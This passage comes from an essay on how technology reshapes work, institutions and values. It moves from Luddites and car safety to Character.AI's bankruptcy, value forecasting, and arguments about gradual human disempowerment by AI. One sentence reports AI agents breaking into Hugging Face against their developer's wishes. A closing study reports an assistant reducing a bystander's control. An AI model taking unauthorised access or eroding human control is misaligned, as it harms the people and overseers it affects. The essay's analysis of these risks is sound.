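Crafts concludes that economists such as Carl Frey, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo should not use the period as a warning that AI will shift income away from workers. He seems to be right that there is only weak evidence of such a shift at the time. But even on the wage series he prefers, an average worker could buy only 11.6% more goods after the 50 years from 1770. Crafts calls this a good outcome because the population was growing rapidly, which in earlier centuries would have cut wages by about a quarter. Workers could not see how much lower their wages might have been, though, and they probably cared more about the price of bread than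 about their share of national income.

From 1811, workers known as Luddites broke knitting frames and other machines, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Trade unions were illegal until 1824. When cotton spinners near Manchester went on strike soon afterwards, mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a machine that could spin without them. In 1825 he patented the self-acting mule, which automated much of the spinners' skilled work. The strikes had changed what engineers invented, but the new machines did not replace the spinners. Lancashire mill owners kept them on to supervise the mules, and the spinners' union remained strong for the rest of the century.

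Campaigns for shorter hours were more successful. Parliament had passed Factory Acts in 1802 and 1819, but it left enforcement to local magistrates, who did little. The Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and created posts for four government inspectors. The inspectors' reports gave reformers evidence for stricter laws. In 1844 Parliament required mill owners to fence off dangerous machinery, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Many men's hours fell too, because a mill could hardly run without the women and teenagers.

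Mill owners responded to these laws by running machines faster to get more from each hour. The historian Andreas Malm argues that the limits on working hours also favoured steam over water power, because mills on rivers had made up for dry weeks by working very long days when the water was high. The laws' effect on child labour is less certain. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that better machines and rising incomes were already reducing it, and that the Act of 1833 only sped up the decline.

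A forecaster in 1820 could not have predicted the ten-hour day from the performance of spinning machines. By 1835, further regulation was more likely because paid inspectors now reported what went on inside the mills.

### Roads, suburbs and safer cars

The American car industry followed a similar path, but cars also changed the places where people lived. Henry Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1908 and less than $300 by the mid-1920s, after he introduced the moving assembly line. Americans owned about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and more than 26 million in 1929. Drivers wanted better roads, and in 1919 Oregon began to tax petrol to pay for them. Every other state did the same within about ten years, so each new driver helped pay for roads that attracted more drivers. In 1956 Congress approved a network of 41,000 miles of motorway and agreed to pay 90% of the cost. Roads and cheap mortgages drew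 families to suburbs where they could hardly manage without a car, and by 1970 more Americans lived in suburbs than in central cities.

The danger was obvious long before this. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device on every car that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. The historian Peter Norton describes how motoring groups then persuaded cities to treat streets as places for cars and to blame "jaywalkers" for getting in the way. For the next four decades, safety policy dealt mostly with drivers, pedestrians and roads, and left car design to manufacturers.

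Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the design of cars for many deaths. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and the resulting scandal helped a safety law pass Congress in 1966. Within two years, new cars had to have features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapsed in a crash. But most people still didn't wear the belts, so the redesigned cars didn't protect them as intended. Belt use rose sharply only after states began to require it in 1984.

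The effect of the 1966 law is hard to isolate. American road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1961. They rose to 5.5 by 1966, when Congress passed the law, and then fell to about 1.1 by 2019. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drove less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect.

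### Lock-in and Collingridge's dilemma

American suburbs are an example of lock-in because millions of homes, shops and workplaces are now too far apart for people to walk between them. The economist Brian Arthur showed how lock-in can also arise from a series of small choices. Suppose that each new user of technology A or B gains an extra benefit *v* from every person who already uses the same one. Somebody who would otherwise prefer B by an amount *d* will still choose A if

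*v*(*n*_A − *n*_B) > *d*

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of existing users. If *d* is 10 and *v* is 0.5, this happens once A is more than 20 users ahead. After that, everybody chooses A and its lead keeps growing. If people who prefer A and people who prefer B are equally common and arrive in random order, one technology is certain to get far enough ahead eventually, but nobody can tell in advance which one. It need not be the better one.

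Economists disagree about how often an inferior technology wins like this. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any rival to the QWERTY keyboard was better. Lock-in also depends on who would have to coordinate a change. No government could move the suburbs with a single instruction, but Sweden's could give the same instruction to every driver, and in 1967, after years of preparation, the country switched from driving on the left to the right in one night.

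In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments can easily change a technology while it is young, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, so he advised decision-makers to expect mistakes, favour technologies that are easy to correct and keep alternatives available. For a forecaster, this means that how hard a decision is to reverse matters as much as its most likely effect.

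However, governments sometimes act late even when they have been warned of the danger. In 1924, when leaded petrol was still new, five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive, and the following year doctors warned a government conference that the fuel could poison the public. But the companies that sold the additive had more influence than the doctors, and the United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s. It did so partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to meet new pollution limits.

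### Who steers invention?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that invention has no fixed direction. Some machines only replace workers, while others give workers new tasks and make them more valuable to employers. Companies and governments choose which kind to develop, and the choice reflects the interests of the people in charge. Workers share in the gains if the technology creates demand for them and they have enough bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later rise in British wages partly to technologies such as railways, which created many new jobs, and partly to unions and the extension of the vote.

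Robert Allen's model produces the same recovery in wages from capital accumulation alone, so we can't infer from the timing of the recovery that institutions caused it. There is better evidence from the car industry that incentives steer invention. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found in 2016 that car makers facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more inventions for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and fewer for combustion engines.

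Critics of Acemoglu and Johnson mainly doubt that anyone can steer invention to benefit workers, because it is hard to tell beforehand which inventions will help them. An engineer can measure a car's fuel use, but the same AI model may replace one person and assist another. Even the inventor's intention is a poor guide, as the self-acting mule shows. This criticism applies most to governments picking individual technologies. It applies less to Acemoglu and Johnson's proposal to reduce taxes on employing people relative to taxes on equipment and software, which doesn't require predicting what a particular invention will do. Their account would lead a forecaster to watch who funds AI research and which costs those funders want to cut.

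### AI models as cultural and social technologies

Most of these comparisons are with machines that move or make things. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think that large AI models are more like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies than steam or electricity. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, leaving out a great deal. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing, which people can then search, rearrange and put to new uses. In this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

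Earlier technologies of this kind led people to create institutions that limited the damage, such as editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulation for markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these appeared only because people inside and outside the industries worked for them over a long period. They also expect conflict between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it, because each side wants a larger share of the income. AI could make culture more uniform, because models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, or more varied, if developers combine models that represent different perspectives.

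The weakest part of their argument is the claim that large models are fundamentally different from agents, and that making them bigger will not change this. They wrote it in early 2025, and companies have since built agents on these models that carry out long tasks. In July 2026, such agents broke into Hugging Face against their developer's wishes. The comparison with print is still useful for understanding how people learn, write and argue with AI, but much less so for forecasting what AI agents will do on their own.

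### Character.AI

Farrell and colleagues describe chatbots as successors to fictional characters such as Peter Rabbit. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, built its business on this resemblance by letting people talk to invented characters or create their own. A 2023 funding round valued the company at $1 billion.

In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, alleging that it was responsible for the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families brought similar cases. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how seven companies' chatbots affected children. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce age checks. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of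 the families, called this a "good first step" but objected that the company had not changed the features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent.

Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites high costs, as well as possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Character.AI was also competing with much larger companies, so it might have failed even without the lawsuits.

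In the bankruptcy, users' private conversations were among the assets for sale. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, they counted more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The states argued that bankruptcy does not exempt a company from privacy law, and that the proposed terms would let a buyer ignore requests to delete data. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to examine the effects on privacy.

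On 2 December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the service running and receive adult users' chats, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

About a year passed between Garcia's lawsuit and the end of open-ended chats for minors, compared with more than four decades between the Cincinnati petition and federal rules on car design. Character.AI could change its product for every user at once, while car makers had to redesign physical cars and wait for owners to replace the old ones. Collingridge's dilemma was therefore weaker for the chatbot but stronger for the chat histories, because a court cannot easily make a buyer forget what it has seen, or recover data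 that has already spread. The lawsuits changed how one company treats minors but did not create a general rule. If the court approves the sale, the new owner can keep offering adults the features that Jain criticised unless another lawsuit or a law forces it to remove them.

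## How human goals change with technology

A forecaster could have learned the goals of the campaigners for shorter factory hours and safer cars by asking them. But people's goals can also change while a technology spreads, sometimes because of it. A forecast that assumes fixed goals can then be wrong about how people will use a machine, even if it correctly predicts what the machine will do. John Danaher observes in *Axiological Futurism* that studies of the future often predict great technological change while assuming that values will stay much the same.

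Four kinds of change are easy to confuse:

- *Means.* People pursue an old goal in a new way. A family washes its clothes in a machine instead of on a washboard.
- *Standards.* People want more of the same thing, or want it done better. The family changes its sheets twice as often.
- *Values.* People start or stop caring about something, or rank it differently. Parents come to want a career for their daughter as much as a marriage.
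- *Who sets the goals.* Different people decide what the work is for. A factory owner sets the pace and quality that a weaver used to set at home.

Forecasters usually model the first kind. The other three can cancel its expected effect, or add effects that nobody was looking for.

### Housework

The time a household spends on laundry is

*H* = *Qt*

where *Q* is the amount of laundry and *t* is the time needed for each unit. A forecaster who saw the electric washing machine coming and held *Q* fixed would have expected *H* to fall along with *t*. In fact, American housewives spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964, according to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, an article by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan. If machines had halved *t* in that time, the amount of laundry handled at home would have had to grow by a factor of 6.2/2.9, or about 2.1.

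Part of the growth in laundry came from higher standards. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one. By the 1980s, the average housewife was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had.

The rest was work that other people used to do. Many families, including some poor ones, had paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry, and they stopped once they owned a machine. The vacuum cleaner arrived as servants were becoming scarcer in American homes. Between 1910 and 1920 their number fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. Cars had a similar effect, because grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the door once their customers could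 drive. A time-use researcher reported in 1974 that women spent about one working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

The best-known figures for total housework come from the sociologist Joann Vanek, who reported in 1974 that women without paid jobs had spent about 52 hours a week on it in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Vanek had worked from published tables, but Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, went back to the original diaries that the US Department of Agriculture had collected from homemakers between 1924 and 1932. They compared these with modern diaries and rejected her conclusion that housework time had not declined. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimated that women of prime working age did about six hours less a week in 1965 than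 in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005.

Some of the disagreement is about whom to count. Vanek's figures are for full-time housewives, while Ramey's average includes women with jobs, who do less housework. Cowan gives 50 to 60 hours a week for the first group and 35 for the second. Between 1950 and 1980 the share of married women in the labour force rose from about 25% to 50%. Taking 55 hours for housewives, that shift alone would lower the average from

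0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 35 = 50 hours

to 45, even if nobody in either group changed her habits. It can't easily explain all of Ramey's later decline, though. A fall of 12 hours would need the employed share to rise by 60 percentage points.

The claim that appliances saved no time is therefore too strong, but they saved much less than their makers promised. Most of the decline came after 1965, when washing machines and vacuum cleaners were already common. Men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the century, and Ramey finds that time per person across the population increased slightly. Forecasts of time saved by AI face the same difficulty. Most Danish chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether they were producing more, producing something better, or doing work that a colleague used to do.

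### The contraceptive pill

Cowan doubts that appliances sent married women out to work. She thinks most of them needed the money, and that washing machines only let them combine paid work and housework without ruining their health. She gives more credit to vaccines and antibiotics, because nursing sick children had once been among the most time-consuming parts of housework. Someone forecasting women's employment in 1930 would have been unlikely to consider medical advances such as penicillin.

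The contraceptive pill is a better-measured case. American regulators approved it in 1960, and married women took it up quickly. Most young single women could not get it, because in many states a doctor needed a parent's consent to prescribe it to an unmarried woman under 21. This changed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, largely because states lowered the age of majority. They did so mainly for unrelated reasons, such as the argument that men old enough to be drafted were old enough to vote.

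Because states changed their laws at different times, the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz could compare women born in the same year who had legal access to the pill at 18 with women who did not, and subtract the lasting differences between states (*The Power of the Pill*, 2002). They expected the pill to make starting a long professional degree less risky, because a student would no longer have to choose between celibacy and a serious chance of pregnancy. They also expected it to let other couples put off marriage, so a woman who waited until she had qualified would still find plenty of unmarried men.

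The national figures changed abruptly. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Almost half of the female college graduates born in 1950 married before 23, compared with fewer than 30% of those born in 1957. In the comparison between states, legal access at 18 lowered a graduate's chance of marrying before 23 by about 2 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the national decline.

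This may understate the effect, because some young women got the pill despite the law, and a later age of marriage among their friends could have influenced women in every state. But the women's movement, new laws against discrimination and legal abortion all arrived in the same few years. Caitlin Myers re-examined the state laws in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017) and found little sign that access to the pill had delayed marriage or motherhood much, though she found that access to abortion had. The pill probably contributed to the change in women's careers, but how much is still disputed.

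It is also unclear whether the women's values changed or only their options. An economist can explain the whole episode with fixed preferences, by assuming that women had always wanted careers and that careers became easier to pursue. Surveys suggest that more than their options changed. About a third of young American women in 1968 expected to be in paid work at 35, and about 80% did by 1979. But some of them may have expected this because they saw older women working, not because they wanted careers more. The distinction matters most to a forecaster when conditions reverse. If only women's options had changed, restoring the old obstacles would bring back the old pattern, whereas a woman who had come to think of herself as a lawyer would look for a way around them.

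### Mapping possible values

Danaher proposes to study such changes systematically, and calls the subject *axiological futurism*, from axiology, the theory of what is good and bad. It aims to map the value systems that future societies might hold and how they might come to hold them. In his account, a value system specifies what is good or bad, whose interests matter, how these things rank, and whether people should maximise a good or simply respect it. People can therefore change a value system in three basic ways, by adding or removing a value, widening or narrowing the range of beings whose interests count, or changing the order of priority.

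The first step in his method is to find the dimensions along which a value can vary. He takes freedom as an example, following the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini. Theories of freedom differ on whether a person is made unfree only by actual interference or also by the mere possibility of it, and on whether all interference counts or only unjustified interference. Together, these two distinctions give four conceptions of freedom. An employee whose boss could read her messages but never does is free on some of them and unfree on others, so the meaning of a law that protects "freedom" at work may change without anyone rewriting it.

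The map soon becomes too large to use. Ten values that a society can rank high or low give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and differences in whose interests count add more. The second step is to look for causes, using history, comparisons between cultures, psychological experiments and computer models, and to rule out combinations that people could not sustain. The third is to have groups from several disciplines do this together, since a single author tends to consider one technology and reach one conclusion.

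Danaher's own map is a triangle. At one corner is a society that relies on individual intelligence and prizes self-reliance and freedom. At another is one that relies on people thinking together and prizes cohesion and common ownership. The third relies on AI for the important thinking and values leisure, play and abundance. Real societies lie somewhere inside the triangle, and AI has only recently made the third corner reachable. Danaher admits that the map is too simple, because it attributes everything to one factor and leaves out much of current politics. It also gives no probabilities. It is more useful for checking a plan than for predicting. A pension system or school curriculum that makes sense at only one corner is riskier than one that makes sense at all three.

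Research on *technomoral change*, the influence of technology and morality on each other, helps explain why goals change. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek describes how a technology can make new actions possible and can change the concepts people use to understand a situation. Ultrasound scans in pregnancy do both. Parents who see the foetus on a screen may begin to think of it as a patient, and a scan that finds a serious abnormality gives them a decision that earlier parents never faced. Verbeek and Olya Kudina studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, and found that people worked out what they meant by privacy as they argued about the device. Such changes make Collingridge's dilemma harder, because regulators who act early lack knowledge of a technology's effects and may also judge those effects by values that users will no longer hold.

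The historian Ian Morris makes the broadest claim of this kind, that the way a society captures energy shapes what it values. Foragers have to share food and can store little, so they favour equality. Farmers need heavy labour and pass land to their children, so they accept hierarchy and control women's sexuality. People in fossil-fuel societies favour political and gender equality and tolerate little violence. Danaher adds that it is probably no accident that slavery was abolished after machines had begun to replace manual labour. But after 1793 the cotton gin, a machine that cleaned raw cotton, made cotton so profitable that the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million by 1860. Energy capture may explain broad differences between societies over thousands of years, but it poorly predicts how one country will change over 70 years.

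### Forecasting values from surveys

A more recent approach is to predict values directly. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave an OpenAI language model the 2010 answers to 16 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans' attitudes that has run since 1972, and asked it to predict the 2024 answers. The model's average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. It got the direction right for 14 of the 15 answers that changed, but usually underestimated the change. For example, support for abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, while the model predicted 46%.

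This was not a true 14-year forecast, because the model's training data ran to September 2021 and could have included later surveys. In a cleaner test, Ghenis used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to predict two answers from 2024:

| Share of Americans who | 2021 | Predicted for 2024 (90% interval) | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See nothing wrong in same-sex relations | 62% | 69% (66–72%) | 55% |
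| Want marijuana to be legal | not given | 73% (70–76%) | 68% |

Acceptance of same-sex relations had risen from 13% in 1990, and the model extended that trend just as acceptance fell. The fall was as large among people under 30 as among any other age group, so a theory that attitudes change as tolerant young people gradually replace their elders would not have predicted it either. Some of the fall may not be real, because 2024 was a heated election year and the survey had moved partly online since the pandemic, which can change how people answer sensitive questions.

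The result illustrates the general objection that forecasts of values may only project the present. Language models learn from what people have already written, and human forecasters have a similar weakness. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 adults how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. People may overestimate how much they changed in the past, so it is uncertain how much they underestimate future change.

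Ghenis responds that short-term reversals matter less than what people would value in given conditions, such as material abundance. He notes that 67% of Americans in the highest-income quarter saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, compared with 43% in the lowest. This fits the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that people who feel secure care less about order and more about self-expression. If AI made everyone richer, values might shift the same way.

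The inference is weak, as Ghenis partly concedes, because richer people also differ in education and in where they live. Even if income did cause the gap, being richer than one's neighbours is not the same as living in a country where everyone has become richer. A forecast of what people would think after calm and well-informed discussion also still depends on the forecaster's own values, because the forecaster decides which discussions qualify. Ghenis accepts that this is a political choice.

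Danaher avoids the objection by not making precise predictions, which protects him from error but also makes his map hard to test. For forecasts of the next 10 or 20 years, the survey evidence supports starting from the long-term trend, using a much wider range than a model produces, and including a real chance that the trend reverses. In Ghenis's broader tests, ranges that should have contained 80% of the answers contained only 59%.

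### Can societies choose their goals?

So far, values have changed mostly as a by-product of other changes. The washing machine, for example, raised standards of cleanliness, though nobody introduced it for that purpose. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) ask whether people could ever steer such changes on purpose. They describe a history in which physics, biological evolution and culture each gave rise to the next force without foresight. Humans can plan, but mostly on a small or medium scale, such as a building or a vaccination campaign.

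Steering the long run would require three things of a sufficiently powerful person or group:

- *Foresight*, enough to see which new forces are emerging and how to shape them.
- *Concern for the long term*, since most people and organisations pursue nearer goals.
- *Coordination*, so that they can carry out what they agree would be good.

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think the world falls far short on all three. They grant that people have made serious attempts, such as the US Constitution, the abolition of slavery and the United Nations, but each had important consequences that the people behind it didn't expect. Much of what shapes the world came about without anyone choosing it. Factory farming, for instance, arose because millions of people each wanted cheap meat, and many of them dislike the result.

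They still think it very likely that somebody will eventually steer effectively, and that AI could make this happen sooner by improving foresight and making agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. A well-informed democracy could do the steering, as could a dictator. But AI could also make deliberate choice harder. Today a company can act on some scruples and still compete, because its rivals also employ people with consciences and cannot expand at will, but rivals run by AI might have neither limit.

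Assadi discusses this second possibility in more detail in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers died, moved away or became farmers themselves. Competition can also change what people value, so even if a later generation gained the power to choose, its choice would reflect goals that competition had already altered.

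Assadi finds only three ways to prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. States could coordinate closely without one, as they did when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals, as the Andaman islanders did before ships could reach them. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without at least one of these, then

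P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given that) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given both)

Suppose someone gives world government a 30% chance, strong coordination without it 40%, and defensive advantage without either 30%. The lower bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%. If the chances were equal at each step, each would have to be about 63% to bring the bound down to 5%. These figures assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first.

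Recent history offers some evidence against the formula's premise. Many countries restrict nuclear power at a cost to their own economies, as Assadi himself points out. Britain accepted a much larger cost to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, which the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 at nearly 2% of national income a year for 60 years. Competitors did not overwhelm it. Assadi replies that this freedom to act against economic interest may be temporary, because modern societies are unusually rich and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out costly practices. If growth and invention eventually stop, competitive pressure could return.

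That argument is about a very distant future. Over the next few decades, most rich societies will probably have enough slack to act on their values even when this makes them less competitive, so a forecast should not assume that the most competitive practice always wins. The two essays also disagree less than their titles suggest. Both treat coordination as essential and scarce, and Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D's optimism depends on coordination improving faster than the competition it has to restrain. A related worry is that people could lose influence in small steps without any rival seizing it, and this could happen much sooner.

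### What mathematicians want

In 2026, mathematicians are arguing about their goals, now that AI routinely proves open conjectures. Winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, have argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

For most of the history of mathematics, the distinction between proof and understanding made little practical difference. A person who proved a hard theorem nearly always understood something new, so universities and prize committees could reward the proof and get the understanding with it. New tools can now produce one without the other. If a survey in 2020 had asked mathematicians whether they valued solving open problems, their answers would not have shown which of the two they would choose, because they had rarely had to choose.

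The record suggests that mathematicians valued understanding before machines began to outdo them in other parts of the work. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, many mathematicians were dissatisfied because the proof explained so little. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand it. The medallists still have a personal stake in the matter, but their argument does not guarantee them a role. If AI becomes better than people at explaining proofs, someone who cares only about understanding should welcome that too.

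The dispute is also about who sets the goals. Companies choose famous problems partly because a solution is easy to advertise, and their choice affects what students and funders think is worth doing. The same issue arises with credit, which the Leiden Declaration reserves for humans. Under that rule, nobody could credit a model with a proof, even one it found alone.

Statements of principle are weak evidence of what a profession will do, because the people who sign them don't control all the rewards. Appointments, prizes and journal policies are better evidence. If universities start to promote people for explaining and organising results that AI has proved, the profession's goal in practice will have moved towards understanding. If they keep counting theorems, mathematicians will have good reason to use AI to produce as many as they can. As with laundry, they could then produce far more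 while working similar hours, without much agreement that anyone wanted the extra output.

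## Whether gradual change could end human control

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over society in small steps, as AI replaces people in institutions that used to need them. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental improvements in AI could end in an *existential catastrophe*, which here means that people permanently lose the ability to influence what their civilisation does. Their argument has five premises:

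1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour, consent and participation.
2. AI will be able to replace people in most of those roles.
3. Competition rewards the companies and governments that replace them.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

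Governments and companies need people to work for them, and this protects people even though nobody designed it as a safeguard. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry about whether they will obey, and a company that treats its staff badly may lose them. AI soldiers and staff would remove both risks. People could still vote and buy things, but most people's spending depends on income from work. If AI systems also wrote most of what people read and became their friends and advisers, culture could change so that ideas spread widely without benefiting the people who hold them.

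Changes in one area would affect the others. A company with large profits from AI can pay for lobbying and media coverage, and favourable laws then help it grow. People who already rely on AI in their private lives may see little reason to object. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence.

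### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxation is a simple way to see how the first premise works. Imagine a country that taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. Automation then raises total income by half, but halves wages:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 120 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from profits | 6 | 18 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 27 |

Schools and clinics cost this government 3 a year, and without them wages would be 20% lower. Closing them would have cost it 3.6 in lost tax before automation, but costs only 1.8 afterwards. If a service costs *c* and raises wages by Δ*W*, and the tax rate on wages is *t*, a government that cared only about revenue would pay for the service when

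*t*Δ*W* > *c*

The government would therefore keep the schools and clinics before automation and close them afterwards, even though it has become richer. Real governments have other reasons to run schools, including elections and concern for children. But automation has removed one reason, and the government now gets two-thirds of its revenue from companies that might threaten to leave.

Many states might not receive the extra money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a scenario in which demand for services responds to automation, and finds that further automation of public services would put more pressure on the budgets of all but two EU members. The main reason is that income moves from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. If foreign investors own the new capital, much of the income escapes tax. In the example above, revenue would fall to 15 if foreigners received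 all the additional profits tax-free.

### What oil states show

A *rentier state* is a country that lives on income from a resource such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a precedent for governments that depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token, goes further and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs, health care and subsidies for citizens. Oil income has allowed these governments to provide for their citizens without giving them much political power.

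*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) had disputed the link with authoritarian rule, arguing that countries with oil may have had weak institutions before they found it, or may depend on oil because their governments stifled other industries. When Haber and Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, the link disappeared. Andersen and Ross replied that it reappears after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over oil income that foreign companies had kept.

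There is fairly good, though contested, evidence that oil income has helped authoritarian governments survive in recent decades. The evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is one, and *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) treats both Norway and Botswana as successes. This suggests that the political effects of AI profits will depend heavily on the institutions a country has when they arrive.

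The comparison may also understate the danger, because a government with oil money still needs soldiers and officials, whereas AI could do their jobs. However, a government can tax an oil field more easily than an AI company, because an oil field can't move abroad.

### Owners, voters and aligned AI

The first premise assumes that institutions serve people fairly well today. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts this and says the whole argument depends on how well institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions partly serve people, so the existence of badly run ones does not refute their claim. But a forecaster would need a baseline to tell whether people are losing influence or never had much.

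Pensioners are another apparent counterexample, because rich democracies treat them generously even though most of them don't work. However, they vote in large numbers, and working people expect to become pensioners themselves. This shows that votes can protect people who aren't economically necessary, but not that they would still do so if hardly anyone were necessary.

One objection to the second premise is that countries can reserve some roles for people by law, as American insurance rules do for radiologists. This protects human influence only if the person in the role can still make a real decision. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a state in which people keep their votes and official titles while automated processes hold the actual power. His argument is conceptual, but the problem is familiar. An official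 with two minutes to approve a 300-page decision has little influence over it.

A more serious objection to the third premise is that companies have owners with strong reasons to stay in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes corporations run by AI, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Even if owners keep control, most people may not. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that brains are distributed fairly evenly, while a small number of people own most capital and even fewer own AI services. The result could be rule by a few rich people, which differs from human disempowerment but would be no better for most people.

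Competition can also push owners towards results that they dislike. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose customers include one another's workers. For example, in an industry of ten equal firms, replacing a worker might save one firm $10,000 but reduce the worker's spending on the industry's products by $30,000. The firm loses only a tenth of those sales, or $3,000, so it gains $7,000 by replacing the worker. The ten firms together lose $20,000, so if they all replace workers this way, they all end up poorer.

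Voters could prevent this by taxing each replacement $27,000, the loss it causes the other nine firms. The model therefore supports the third premise only where governments cannot or will not act. It also has a single industry and fixed wages, and the problem disappears if workers quickly find other jobs that pay as much. So far, payroll data do not show widespread job losses.

AI systems could also act on people's behalf. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that widely available AI agents could draft policy proposals and run campaigns for citizens' groups that cannot afford staff, but could equally amplify the influence of elites. Helping one person can also harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI assistant that helped one user while a bystander shared the space. In one set of tests, the assistant reduced the bystander's control in 96% of the generated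 settings when it worked out the user's goal and pursued it, and in 27% when it tried to give the user more options. Aligned AI could therefore protect people, but only if most people have it and somebody settles the conflicts between their assistants.

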